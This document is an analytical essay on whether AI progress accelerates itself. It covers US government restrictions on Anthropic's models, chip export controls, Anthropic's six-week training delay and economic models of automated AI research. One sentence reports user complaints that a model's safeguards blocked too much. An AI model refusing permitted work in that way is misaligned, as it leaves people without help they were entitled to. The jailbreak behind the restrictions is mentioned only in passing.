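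The reported trigger was a *jailbreak*, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Amazon had told the government about it, and the White House worried that China could use it, according to the risk-analysis firm RANE (2026). Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the method had found only a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but if it was right, capability alone can't explain why the government restricted Anthropic's models but not GPT-5.5.

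The government's treatment of GPT-5.6 is evidence against a purely political explanation, since the administration had no comparable quarrel with OpenAI. The Center for American Progress thinks OpenAI agreed to the limited release partly because it had seen what happened to Anthropic. Even if that is right, it doesn't explain why the government asked for a limited release. Politics probably affected which company the government acted against first and how harshly, while the models' growing capability gave it a reason to control them at all.

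This is also a problem to apply to the AI graph, which has an equilibrium only if restriction responds to the *pace* of capability growth. The government seems to have responded to Mythos's level of capability instead.

How officials define a powerful model partly determines whether restriction follows the pace of progress or the level of capability. If they use a fixed score on a hacking test, more models will pass it each year, and the scheme will cover more of the industry without any new decision. If they redefine "powerful" each year to mean the best models of the time, steady progress will leave the scheme about as strict as before. Outsiders can't tell which definition applies because the government finished the framework in August but hadn't published it by mid-October (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

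Some people in the AI industry do respond to how fast AI is advancing. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to the think tank IFP. In September, Anthropic's chief executive argued for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), citing a drastic speed-up in AI since about the summer. Both are requests for restriction, which governments don't have to grant.

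The November elections may lead to more restriction, but they haven't yet. Democrats won both houses of Congress and take control in January 2027, but new laws would still need Trump's signature. *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, by the law firm WilmerHale, describes AI as a newly prominent issue, with candidates of both parties campaigning on job losses, children's use of chatbots and electricity bills blamed on data centres. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* judged that AI didn't seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. The president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, so the result is weak evidence that voters want stricter AI rules.

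### Forces that loosen the rules

AI progress can also create pressure for *fewer* rules. The law firm DWT (2025) explains that Trump signed an order on 11 December 2025 intended to override or penalise burdensome state regulation of AI, so that the United States "wins the AI race". The more AI matters to national power, the worse it seems to fall behind China. But fear of China also contributed to the export controls six months later. Rivalry therefore has effects of both signs, since it loosens limits on what American companies may build but restricts whom they may sell it to.

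Industry lobbying is easier to trace. The rejected May draft of the testing order allowed the government up to 90 days' access to a new model, and some industry officials had pushed for 14. The signed version allowed 30, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The signed order was weaker than the draft but still stricter than having no order. The weakening fits the lobbying arrow from revenue to restriction that the pausing model suggests, although we don't know how much of the change the lobbying caused.

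In Europe, the main pressure has been concern about competitiveness. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems by up to 16 months, as part of a package meant to simplify digital regulation for businesses. The technical standards that companies needed to comply also weren't ready, and the US government was pressing Europe to relax its digital rules. Either factor could have led to a postponement even if AI had not advanced.

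Governments can also tighten and loosen rules at the same time. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight in late September 2026. Trump backed building more data centres on the same occasion, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). The AI graph combines both kinds of limit in one variable, G, so it can't show whether restriction rose or fell that day.

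Overall, the American evidence of 2026 favours a plus sign on the link from A to G, at least for federal control of the strongest models. But this evidence comes from one country in one year, under an unusually changeable administration. The link might also become too slow to matter. Chan and colleagues argue that AI could advance faster than normal policymaking if it automates its own development, and that governments should therefore prepare rules in advance and activate them when evidence of danger appears.

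### Did the June controls slow AI?

If the June controls came from a political quarrel, their cause was outside the graph, so they are poor evidence about what causes restriction but a better test of its effects. The results aren't very informative, however. The 19 days without Mythos and Fable came at the end of a quarter in which Anthropic's revenue more than doubled, and Amodei thought AI sped up that summer.

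That doesn't show that restriction is harmless. The controls mainly stopped Anthropic from selling two models and didn't stop it or anyone else from training new ones. Anthropic's foreign researchers also lost the right to use the company's best models, which could have slowed their work, but nobody has published a measurement of this. A lasting ban might have done much more harm by cutting the revenue that pays for compute.

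Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), written while the controls were still in force, warned that they could slow American innovation and help Chinese companies sell competing models abroad. Anthropic argued that the government would essentially halt all releases of leading models if it applied the same standard to everyone. Both predictions concern lasting controls, so they went untested when the controls were removed early.

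### Data centres that residents stop

Local opposition to data centres also restricts AI, by blocking or delaying their construction. Data Center Watch, which tracks this opposition in the United States, counted $64 billion of projects affected between May 2024 and March 2025, with $18 billion blocked and $46 billion delayed. Over the next three months, from late March to June 2025, it counted another $98 billion blocked or delayed.

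The case for a real slowdown is that good sites are scarce. A data centre needs land, a grid connection and usually water, and a company that loses a site may wait years for another connection. If each new project also takes longer because residents have learned how to fight it, the whole industry's computing power grows more slowly.

One counterargument is that companies can build elsewhere. If residents stop a project and the developer opens the same data centre in another state nine months later than planned, the loss is nine months of that data centre's computing power rather than the whole investment. Most of the $64 billion was only delayed, and the $18 billion that opponents blocked is less than 3% of the nearly $700 billion that the largest cloud companies planned to spend in 2026 alone. The number of blocked projects could also rise simply because companies are proposing more projects.

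It also isn't clear that AI progress causes this opposition. Residents often object to noise, water use and higher electricity bills, which depend on how much companies build rather than on model capability. Representing these objections would need an arrow from compute spending to restriction, which the AI graph lacks. However, the Center for American Progress thinks anger at data centres partly reflects growing distrust of AI itself, in which case capability contributes too.

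Planning refusals reduce the building of data centres before they affect research, so the graph also needs an arrow from G to K. The two missing arrows form a balancing loop, in which more building provokes opposition, which limits building.

### Chip controls and efficient Chinese models

Some people argue that restriction can instead speed AI up. Their main example is the American ban on selling advanced AI chips to China, which began in October 2022 and became stricter a year later.

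In December 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model called V3. According to its technical report, the main training took 2.8 million chip-hours on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, at a rental cost of about $5.6 million. Nvidia had designed the H800 to comply with the first American rules. It was a version of the H100 that exchanged data with other chips more slowly. Meta had used 30.8 million H100 hours, eleven times as many, to train the largest version of Llama 3.1, which it released five months before V3. V3 matched or beat that model on most of the tests in DeepSeek's report.

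The best evidence that the controls helped cause this efficiency is the code DeepSeek's team wrote to reduce the time its chips spent waiting for data from each other. This delay was a bigger problem on the H800 than on the H100, so a company that could buy as many H100s as it liked would have had less reason to write this code.

But much of the saving had other causes. V3 uses only about a twentieth of its parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, to process each word. This makes training much cheaper, and researchers had developed the technique before the controls. Every AI company also benefits from cheaper training, even when chips are plentiful. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the chip ban, not money.

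An increase in efficiency isn't enough by itself to reverse the sign of the link. If export controls leave a developer with a quarter of the chips it would otherwise have had, it comes out ahead only if it gets more than four times as much from each chip as it would have without the controls. If its efficiency would have doubled anyway, it needs more than an eightfold gain over its starting level.

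The controls could still have sped up AI worldwide if they caused DeepSeek's discoveries and those discoveries helped everyone else more than the lost chips hurt China. DeepSeek published its methods, so American developers with many more chips could copy them. Nobody has shown that the controls had this effect, but the same rule could slow AI in one country and speed it up elsewhere.

The effect on Chinese chipmakers is also disputed. The controls guaranteed them customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia, and in May 2024 China set up a new state fund of 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion, for its semiconductor industry. But China had made self-sufficiency in chips a goal in its 2015 industrial plan, long before the controls. The United States also restricts sales of the machines that make advanced chips, which limits how many China can produce. The controls have probably reduced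 China's supply of computing power so far, but they may lead to a stronger competitor to Nvidia in the long run.

### Licences, incumbents and trust

Rules could also help AI companies earn more, which is the licensing arrow from restriction to revenue in the earlier example. This might happen because large companies can afford to comply and small ones can't. After the June controls, Anthropic said it would work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on an industry standard for rating jailbreaks. If regulators adopted a standard that these four companies had written, newcomers might find it expensive to meet.

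Europe's data protection law, the GDPR, had measurable effects in another industry. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, followed more than 27,000 websites when the law took effect in 2018. A week later, the websites were using 15% fewer outside technology suppliers for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to drop small suppliers, so the market became 17% more concentrated, mostly to the benefit of Google and Facebook.

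This supports the idea that rules can favour incumbents, but not that they raise an industry's total revenue. Websites bought from fewer suppliers overall, and the rise in concentration mostly disappeared by the end of the year, except in advertising. A larger share for Anthropic or OpenAI raises R only if customers also spend more in total. A dominant company might invest its extra profits in compute, but it might also have less reason to improve its models.

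The other possible reason is trust. A hospital or bank can't easily check whether a model is safe, so it might buy more AI if a regulator had approved it. But Anthropic's experience suggests that safeguards can also put customers off. It required itself to keep Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, and admitted that this had "real costs" with customers. Many users also complained that Fable's safeguards blocked too much.

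Companies seem to value predictable rules. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reports that some people in the industry wished for a return to Biden-style regulation after the sudden controls of June. Bove points out that the risk of the government switching off Anthropic's models at will could have damaged the company's plan to sell shares. Replacing an arbitrary power with a clear rule might therefore attract investment, even if the rule were just as strict. That wouldn't reverse the sign of restriction's effect, because G measures how severe the limits are, not how predictable they are.

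### One country or the whole world

For most of these episodes, the size and even the sign of the effect depend on whose progress we measure. Suppose American developers are nine months ahead of Chinese ones and stop completely, while the Chinese carry on at their old pace. After nine months, the Chinese models match the American ones, and the world's best AI starts to improve again. Even a ten-year American pause would delay the world's best AI by only nine months. The delay would be longer if Chinese developers relied on copying American models and slowed down once they had nothing new to copy.

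Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, a response from the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) thinks that making advanced AI safe will take many years of slowdown, far more than this lead allows. Lifland therefore wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international agreement.

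In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He wants to slow AI development, coordinate with China on safety and keep the chip controls. Limiting China's chips would preserve the lead that lets American companies slow down. If the controls have instead made Chinese developers more efficient, there is less time for a slowdown.

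Published models are another gap in national rules. Khawam points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) that developers lose control of a model once they publish its *weights*, the numbers that make it work. The American government could withdraw Fable because Anthropic ran it on computers it controlled, but the government couldn't have withdrawn a Chinese model that thousands of people had already downloaded.

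### Anthropic's delay

Companies can also restrain themselves. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as calling the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In the AI Futures Project's model, the pause delays the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, an estimate Lifland thinks is slightly too low.

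The numbers differ so much because Anthropic delayed a training run but not its research. While they wait, its staff can keep looking for better methods with the help of AI agents and the company's existing models, and the model they start training in January can use whatever they find.

A single delay (a pulse) sets back every later milestone by the same amount, while a standing rule (a press) causes a delay that grows for as long as the rule lasts. If all progress stopped for six weeks and then resumed at its old pace, every later milestone would arrive six weeks late, whether it had been one year away or five. If a rule instead made progress 10% slower for good, a milestone ten months away would arrive about 1.1 months late, and one twenty months away about 2.2 months late.

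Amodei also proposed a standing rule requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much better model to improve future ones. Anthropic will try a 14-day version. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much such rules would delay superintelligence. Lifland gives estimates for two earlier milestones.

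| Standing wait | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | about 2 months (for 60 to 90 days) | 3.5 to 5 months (for 60 to 90 days) | 126 days |

The total delay to superintelligence is more than twice the length of each wait because the rule applies again to every new model. Researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse, and this limits the delay. Even the 60-day rule gains about four months, compared with the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped pacing might provide. All these figures come from one forecasting model, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation, and Lifland describes his estimates as highly uncertain. They also assume that the rule stays in force, whereas Anthropic has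 called its 14-day wait an experiment.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) dismisses the 14-day wait as hopelessly short. But RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, points out that Anthropic is also moving many researchers from improving capabilities to safety work. That could slow its progress more than the training run's delay, and the estimate of two or three days doesn't include it.

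Amodei said the training delay wasn't a response to an accident. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) covers the announcement, which came less than two weeks after Anthropic's share offering. The shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, according to a Reuters report cited in *AI* (Parekh, 2026). Investors at least didn't punish the company for slowing down, perhaps because they agreed with its critics that six weeks would make little difference.

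G covers only legal and official limits, so it excludes voluntary restraint. If companies slow down *because* AI is advancing quickly, as Amodei says Anthropic is doing, then capability growth slows itself, and the restraint belongs in the contested self-effect of A. This would help offset the gains from automated research, but only while companies were willing to let their rivals catch up.

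## Growth models that put numbers on the loops

Surveys, company accounts and policy episodes support most of the signs in the AI graph, but they don't show how strong the loops are. Whether AI progress can sustain its own acceleration depends on that strength, which two economic models from 2026 quantify. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models research and the wider economy together and finds that automating a modest share of the work could be enough to sustain acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues focus on AI research and conclude that its feedback loop was still too weak to do so in September 2026, though it was getting stronger.

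### Below one, at one and above one

Both models build on Jones's equation, so the key quantity is the elasticity E. This is the percentage by which the yearly improvement in algorithmic efficiency rises when efficiency rises by 1%, with the number of staff and chips fixed. In this table, the first doubling of efficiency always takes a year.

| E | Second doubling | Third doubling | Fifth doubling |
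|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 years | 2 years | 4 years |
| 1 | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year |
| 1.5 | 0.7 years | 6 months | 3 months |

Growth slows in the top row, holds steady in the middle row, and accelerates in the bottom row, where all the doublings together take only 3.4 years.

If staff and chips keep growing instead, growth in the top row settles at a steady rate above zero. AI's help offsets a fraction *s*/β of diminishing returns, where *s* and β are the two parts of capability's self-effect. This fraction is the total feedback *g* in Mason's formula, so growth settles only if the fraction is below one.

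### Software, hardware and the rest of the economy

When several fields help each other, one percentage is not enough. Cunningham and colleagues explain that Davidson's team uses a matrix whose entries show how much a 1% rise in one stock raises the yearly improvement in another. Growth accelerates if the matrix's largest eigenvalue is above one.

In the earlier runaway case of software and hardware, if software gets 1% better and hardware gets 2.08% better, the yearly improvement in software rises by 0.5 × 2.08 = 1.04%, and the yearly improvement in hardware rises by 0.5 × 1 + 0.8 × 2.08 = 2.16%. Each yearly improvement rises by 1.04 times as much as its stock, so both fields grow faster. This common multiple is the eigenvalue. In the stable case with φ = 0.4, it is 0.97.

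For a whole economy, the test becomes

f_Y + f_S/β_S + f_H/β_H + f_A/((1 − α)β_A) > 1

Each f is the share of tasks that AI has automated in one area: production of goods and services (Y), software research (S), hardware research (H) or research on all other technology (A). This A is not the capability variable in the AI graph. Each β measures diminishing returns in one kind of research, and 1 − α is the share of output that goes to workers.

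We can find these terms by following a 1% rise in effective compute, which is the quality of AI software times the quality of chips times the number of chips:

1. AI does a share f_S of software research, so research effort rises by f_S percent. After diminishing returns, software gets f_S/β_S percent better.
2. Hardware gets f_H/β_H percent better for the same reason.
3. Other technology gets f_A/β_A percent better, which raises output. Companies invest part of the extra output, which raises output again. These rounds of investment add up to f_A/((1 − α)β_A) percent more output, and so more chips.
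4. AI also does part of the work of producing goods, which adds another f_Y percent after the same rounds of investment.

If the four increases add up to more than 1%, each pass through the loops produces a larger increase than the one before. The software and hardware increases make up the technological loop, and the other two make up the economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research.

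The table below uses β values of 1 for software, 0.2 for hardware and 3.1 for other technology, with 1 − α at 0.6.

| Sector | Feedback if AI does all the work | Share AI must do for this sector alone to reach one |
|---|---|---|
| Goods and services | 1 | 100% |
| Software research | 1 | 100% |
| Hardware research | 5 | 20% |
| Other research | 0.54 | impossible |

Automating all of software research therefore only just reaches the threshold, while automating more than 20% of hardware research crosses it without any other automation. If AI does the same share of the work everywhere, the threshold is about 13%, because the four contributions add up to 7.54 times that share. At 10% everywhere, feedback is about 0.75, so growth would settle, but the loops would make the effect of any lasting push about four times as large.

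### How fast ideas get harder to find

Hardware matters so much because its diminishing returns are weak. If research effort grows by 7% a year, a β of 0.2 gives progress of 35% a year, roughly the historical pace of computer chips. A β of 1 gives 7%, and a β of 3.1 gives about 2%.

The values for hardware and for other technology match estimates in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom and colleagues, 2020), which compared progress with research effort across American industries. Cunningham and colleagues cite it as evidence that steady progress needs ever more research in fields from agriculture to semiconductors. The low value for hardware comes from decades in which chipmakers kept shrinking transistors, so the threshold will rise if physical limits make returns worse, as Forethought expects.

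The estimate for software is the least certain. Forethought's measure of returns, *r*, is 1/β, so its software estimate corresponds to a β of about 0.8, with a range of 0.3 to 2.5. Fully automated software research gives feedback of 3.6 at the low end of this range and 0.4 at the high end.

This range is wide enough to change whether growth runs away in Davidson and colleagues' best-known simulation. They calibrated it to trends in AI progress and assumed that AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. In the simulation, growth becomes infinite within six years. With the β values above, total feedback is 1 for software, 0.25 for hardware, 0.05 for goods and 0.03 for other research, or 1.33 in all. If *r* for software is 0.4 instead of 1, the total falls to 0.73 and growth doesn't run away. The total reaches the break-even level of 1 when *r* is about 0.67.

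The simulation starts from a level of automation that AI hasn't reached, so the six years aren't a forecast from today. Even 5% may be more than AI now does in most industries. In a survey of over 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten said AI had had no effect on their company's productivity or employment in the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

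### Where the 15% threshold comes from

Cunningham and colleagues leave the economic loops out of their calibration, partly because those loops work more slowly. What remains is their *core feedback loop*: better algorithms make models more capable, and more capable models help to improve algorithms. It sustains acceleration if three numbers multiply to more than one:

- The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, which equals 1/β when each extra unit of effort helps in full. Cunningham and colleagues use estimates from around 2024 in which both roughly tripled each year, so the return is one.
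- The response of capability to efficiency comes from Epoch AI's capability index. Models trained with 2.72 times as much compute score about 6.5 points higher, which is 4.5 points for each doubling. Cunningham and colleagues assume that better algorithms raise the score in the same way.
- The last number is how much each extra point raises research effort. Nobody has measured it well.

The first two numbers multiply to 6.5, so the last must be above 1/6.5, or about 15% per point. If a developer doubles its efficiency, its models gain 4.5 points. For growth to keep its pace, those 4.5 points must double research effort. An increase of about 15% per point, compounded continuously, is just enough to do that.

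This threshold is demanding. Epoch AI gives OpenAI's o3 a score of 147 in April 2025 and GPT-5.4 Pro a score of 159 in March 2026, a pace of about 13 points a year. To meet the threshold at that pace, better AI would have to make research about seven times as productive every year.

AI has actually delivered an estimated gain of 9% per point, based on spreading Anthropic's reported fourfold gain over 16 points. Multiplying this by 6.5 gives total feedback of about 0.56, or about 0.28 if research as a whole only doubled in speed. For feedback to reach one, researchers would have needed a nearly twelvefold gain over the same 16 points.

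The return to research is just as important as the fourfold figure, which has had most of the attention. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of how fast efficiency grows. The next table shows the threshold each estimate implies if research effort still triples each year.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Return to research | Gain needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 0.37 | 42% |
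| 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold | 1 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

If the tenfold estimate is right, the threshold is below 9% and acceleration was already self-sustaining. That estimate covers the whole process of developing a model, while the two lowest estimates cover only pretraining, so it may be the right one to use.

Research budgets suggest a figure lower than 9%. Older estimates in the paper imply that one index point is worth roughly 15% to 30% more AI workers. If running those workers uses a tenth of the research budget, and the company spends its money efficiently, a point adds 1.5% to 3% to research effort. For a point to add 15%, the company would have to spend at least half its research budget on running AI. No developer has published what share of its research budget goes to running AI. The estimates also date from 2023, before companies used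 AI agents for research.

Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to rise. They point out that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, which was of little use to anyone writing code. A model that can complete an experiment also saves more time than one that can finish a line of code.

The answer also depends on what the model leaves out. In Davidson and colleagues' formula, feedback of 0.56 in the core loop corresponds to AI doing 56% of software research when β_S is one. Total feedback would then exceed one if AI also did about 9% of hardware research, even with no other automation. A loop too weak to cause runaway growth by itself can therefore be part of a system that produces it, although better hardware takes longer to arrive than better software.

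### What the evidence since September implies

The most detailed new evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Scores on Anthropic's version of the capability index were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, but only 1.4 times as fast when METR included every developer's models.

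METR guesses that AI caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up, though EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR cited no decisive evidence for this. If the guess is right, AI alone raised the pace about 1.8-fold. Feedback of 0.44 would raise the pace by that much and no further, since 1/(1 − 0.44) is about 1.8. With feedback above one, the pace would also reach that level but would keep rising. A single measurement of the pace can't distinguish these cases.

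The same problem affects a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the company meets the threshold when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI helped much, and AI is plausibly the reason. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed it, and the company told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models of mid-July had crossed the company's early-warning threshold. But a lasting doubling requires feedback of only 0.5. Cotra's extrapolation to superintelligence within a year applies only if the acceleration compounds, so that each gain in speed produces a further gain.

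METR's team looked for signs that the acceleration would stop. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that they observed no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. This is the best evidence so far that feedback could keep rising, but outsiders can't check it because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

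The fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss is harder to interpret. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite being almost three years apart, which fits with OpenAI having worked through a backlog. Overall, the new evidence makes feedback below 0.3 less likely than it seemed in September, but it doesn't show that feedback has passed 1.

### How a link weakens without changing sign

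Both calibrations treat the strength of each link as a constant. Cunningham and colleagues also consider what happens when AI can improve only part of the process. Suppose training a model involves two necessary steps and AI helps with only the second. The computing costs of the steps add up, so overall efficiency A is given by

1/A = 1/A1 + 1/A2

where A1 and A2 are the efficiencies of the two steps. If each step takes 50 hours and AI makes the second ten times as efficient, the total falls from 100 hours to 55. Overall efficiency rises only 1.8-fold. Even if the second step took no time at all, efficiency could only double.

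To see how this affects a feedback loop, suppose that the first step never improves and that a 1% rise in overall efficiency makes AI's yearly improvement to the second step 5% larger. The 5% is illustrative.

| Efficiency of second step (A2) | Overall efficiency (A) | Effect on A of 1% more A2 | Growth rate of A, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 times | 1 times | 0.5% | 1 times |
| 2 times | 1.33 times | 0.33% | 1.4 times |
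| 4 times | 1.6 times | 0.2% | 1.05 times |
| 10 times | 1.82 times | 0.09% | 0.36 times |
| 100 times | 1.98 times | 0.01% | 0.006 times |

Growth accelerates at first, and someone measuring it then might conclude that it would run away. By the time the second step is ten times as efficient, growth has fallen to about a third of its original rate. Cunningham and colleagues call this a *growth spurt*. Every link stays positive throughout, so a signed graph drawn at the start would still be correct at the end.

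A link can also weaken because a technique can only be improved so far. If software uses a chip at 50% of its theoretical speed, no researcher can make the software more than twice as fast.

One experiment suggests that AI agents run out of easy improvements. METR had agents speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train quickly. Cunningham and colleagues report that the agents found their first improvements cheaply, but progress roughly levelled off once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. Human contributors' time cost about $2,500 for each further 1% of speed, and their returns diminished much more slowly. The experiment covered only one small public problem, and newer agents may get further.

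### Scarce experiments and algorithms that need scale

If a laboratory has ten times as many ideas but no more chips to test them on, its progress depends on how well ideas can make up for scarce experiments. If its rate of progress is proportional to the square root of the number of ideas, it progresses 3.2 times as fast. If ideas and experiments combine like the two steps above, it progresses 1.8 times as fast, and no number of additional ideas can more than double its original rate.

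In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how easily AI companies can swap researchers for chips, and vice versa. They looked at how companies divided their budgets as the prices of the two changed, since a company that can swap them easily should buy more of whichever gets cheaper. Cunningham and colleagues describe the results as inconclusive. Part of the difficulty is that nobody knows whether useful experiments must grow along with the largest models. If a small experiment can show whether an idea will work at full size, today's chips are enough for many more tests; otherwise, each new generation of models makes experiments more expensive.

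In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found that better algorithms cut the compute needed for pretraining about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scales, but only 1.5-fold at small ones. Past progress may therefore have depended on ever larger training runs. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme formula, in which capability equals training compute (T) multiplied by the smaller of T and algorithm quality (A). If T is 100, improving A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Improving A further to 1,000 adds nothing until the developer buys more compute.

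Buying more compute may eventually become difficult too. If the largest cloud companies' capital spending kept quadrupling every three years or so, it would equal the world's current GDP in about eleven years. Halperin describes this limit as running out of GDP.

The economist Benjamin Jones (2025) argues in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* that adding AI labour helps less and less when some research tasks still need a person. Economists call such tasks *weak links* because they limit the whole process however good the rest becomes. If tasks that only people can do take up half of a project's time, AI can at most double the project's speed.

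### Progress in narrow skills

AI could also become very good at improving algorithms without becoming as good at anything else. Cunningham and colleagues separate the *narrow* skills that speed up AI research from the *broad* ones that raise economic output. Only narrow skills need to improve for the core loop to run. Such uneven progress is most likely in software and mathematics, because a computer can quickly check whether an answer is right. It is much harder to check whether a business strategy was good.

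If this happened, AI research could accelerate while revenue grew at its old pace. In the AI graph, the arrow from A to R would weaken, and so would the whole investment loop. Companies would then find it harder to pay for the compute their faster research needed. A general capability index might also rise quickly if it relied mostly on questions with easily checked answers.

### Replies from those who expect acceleration

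The main reply to the bottleneck argument is that bottlenecks can move, and Davidson and colleagues find that growth can still be explosive if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. Suppose people are needed for half of a project's time, and AI learns to do half of the remaining human tasks each year. The project can now run at most twice as fast as it used to, rising to four times as fast next year and eight times the year after. Because this limit doubles every year, it still allows rapid growth. But the reply assumes that the last tasks are no harder to automate than earlier ones, while people who make the bottleneck argument expect them to be harder.

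The finding about scale may reflect developers' incentives. They had ever more compute, so they had reason to look for algorithms that worked best in large training runs. If compute stopped growing, Cunningham and colleagues suggest, AI researchers might look for algorithms that make better use of small runs, as university laboratories already do. Economists call this *directed technical change*. Such a shift is plausible, but past data can't show how well it would work, because the leading companies have never had to try it.

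AI can also make itself cheaper to run. A company that halves the cost of running its agents can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Cunningham and colleagues show that this adds a second loop to the core loop, and that their combined strength can exceed one even when neither does alone. They think the second loop is weak at present, because the NanoGPT agents gained little from more spending.

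A system that is good only at improving algorithms might discover one that learns new subjects from very few examples. Its progress would then quickly spread to many other subjects.

### Disagreements about signs and about sizes

Nearly everyone in this debate agrees on the arrows and their signs. AI helps research, research gets harder as it advances, and more compute raises capability. Most of the disagreements, including the one over the sign of capability's effect on itself, are about sizes: how steeply returns diminish in software, how much of the work AI can do, and how well clever ideas can replace experiments.

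A few disagreements are about whether an arrow exists at all. If better algorithms add nothing without more compute, the effect of automated research on capability disappears once compute stops growing. If progress stays confined to narrow skills, the arrow from A to R might also disappear. Either change would alter the signed graph's predictions. For example, removing the arrow from A to R would break the investment loop.

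The remaining dispute is whether the links are getting stronger or weaker, which a signed graph doesn't record. Cunningham and colleagues expect each point of capability to help research more than the last, while the bottleneck arguments imply that each point will eventually help less. Both may be right at different times, because AI's help could grow as it takes over more of the work and then shrink once only the hardest tasks are left. Feedback of about 0.5 in 2026 could therefore still pass 1 in 2027, or peak just below it.

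## Delays, large pushes and signs that change

Even if researchers measured the strength of every link in the AI graph exactly, they could still predict the wrong outcome, because some effects take years to appear and a positive link can become negative once the economy has changed enough.

### When a correction comes too late

Restriction and capability growth form a balancing loop of two links. If both variables damp themselves, the signs alone prove that the pair is stable. But the proof assumes that restriction starts to increase the moment capability growth speeds up. In practice, officials first have to notice the change, agree on a response and put it into force.

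The simplest model of this delay has one variable, u, the gap between capability growth and its steady rate:

change in u per year = −w × (u as it was τ years earlier)

Here w is the correction rate and τ is the delay. Suppose w is 1 a year, τ is two years, and growth has been one point too fast for at least two years when new rules take effect. The rules take one point a year off growth, so the gap closes after a year. But they still respond to growth as it was two years earlier, so after another year growth is one point too slow. It reaches its lowest point, 1.5 points too slow, three years after the rules take effect. The delayed correction then overshoots in the other direction, and growth is 2.1 points too fast just before the end of the seventh year.

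The pattern depends only on w × τ. Haskovec (2020), in *Exponential decay for negative feedback loop with distributed delay*, sets out the cases. The gap closes smoothly if the product is at most 1/e, about 0.37. Above that, growth overshoots but still settles, until the product reaches π/2, about 1.57. Beyond π/2, the swings get wider and wider. With w at 1 a year, the cases look like this:

| Delay | w × τ | Result |
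|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.25 | smooth return |
| 6 months | 0.5 | slight overshoot |
| 1 year | 1 | each cycle is 22% as wide as the last |
| 18 months | 1.5 | each cycle is 88% as wide as the last |
| 2 years | 2 | each cycle is 1.9 times as wide as the last |

Haskovec measures time in units that make the correction rate w equal to one, and *Delayed Dynamics with Transient Resonating Oscillations* (2022) gives the same limits for any w.

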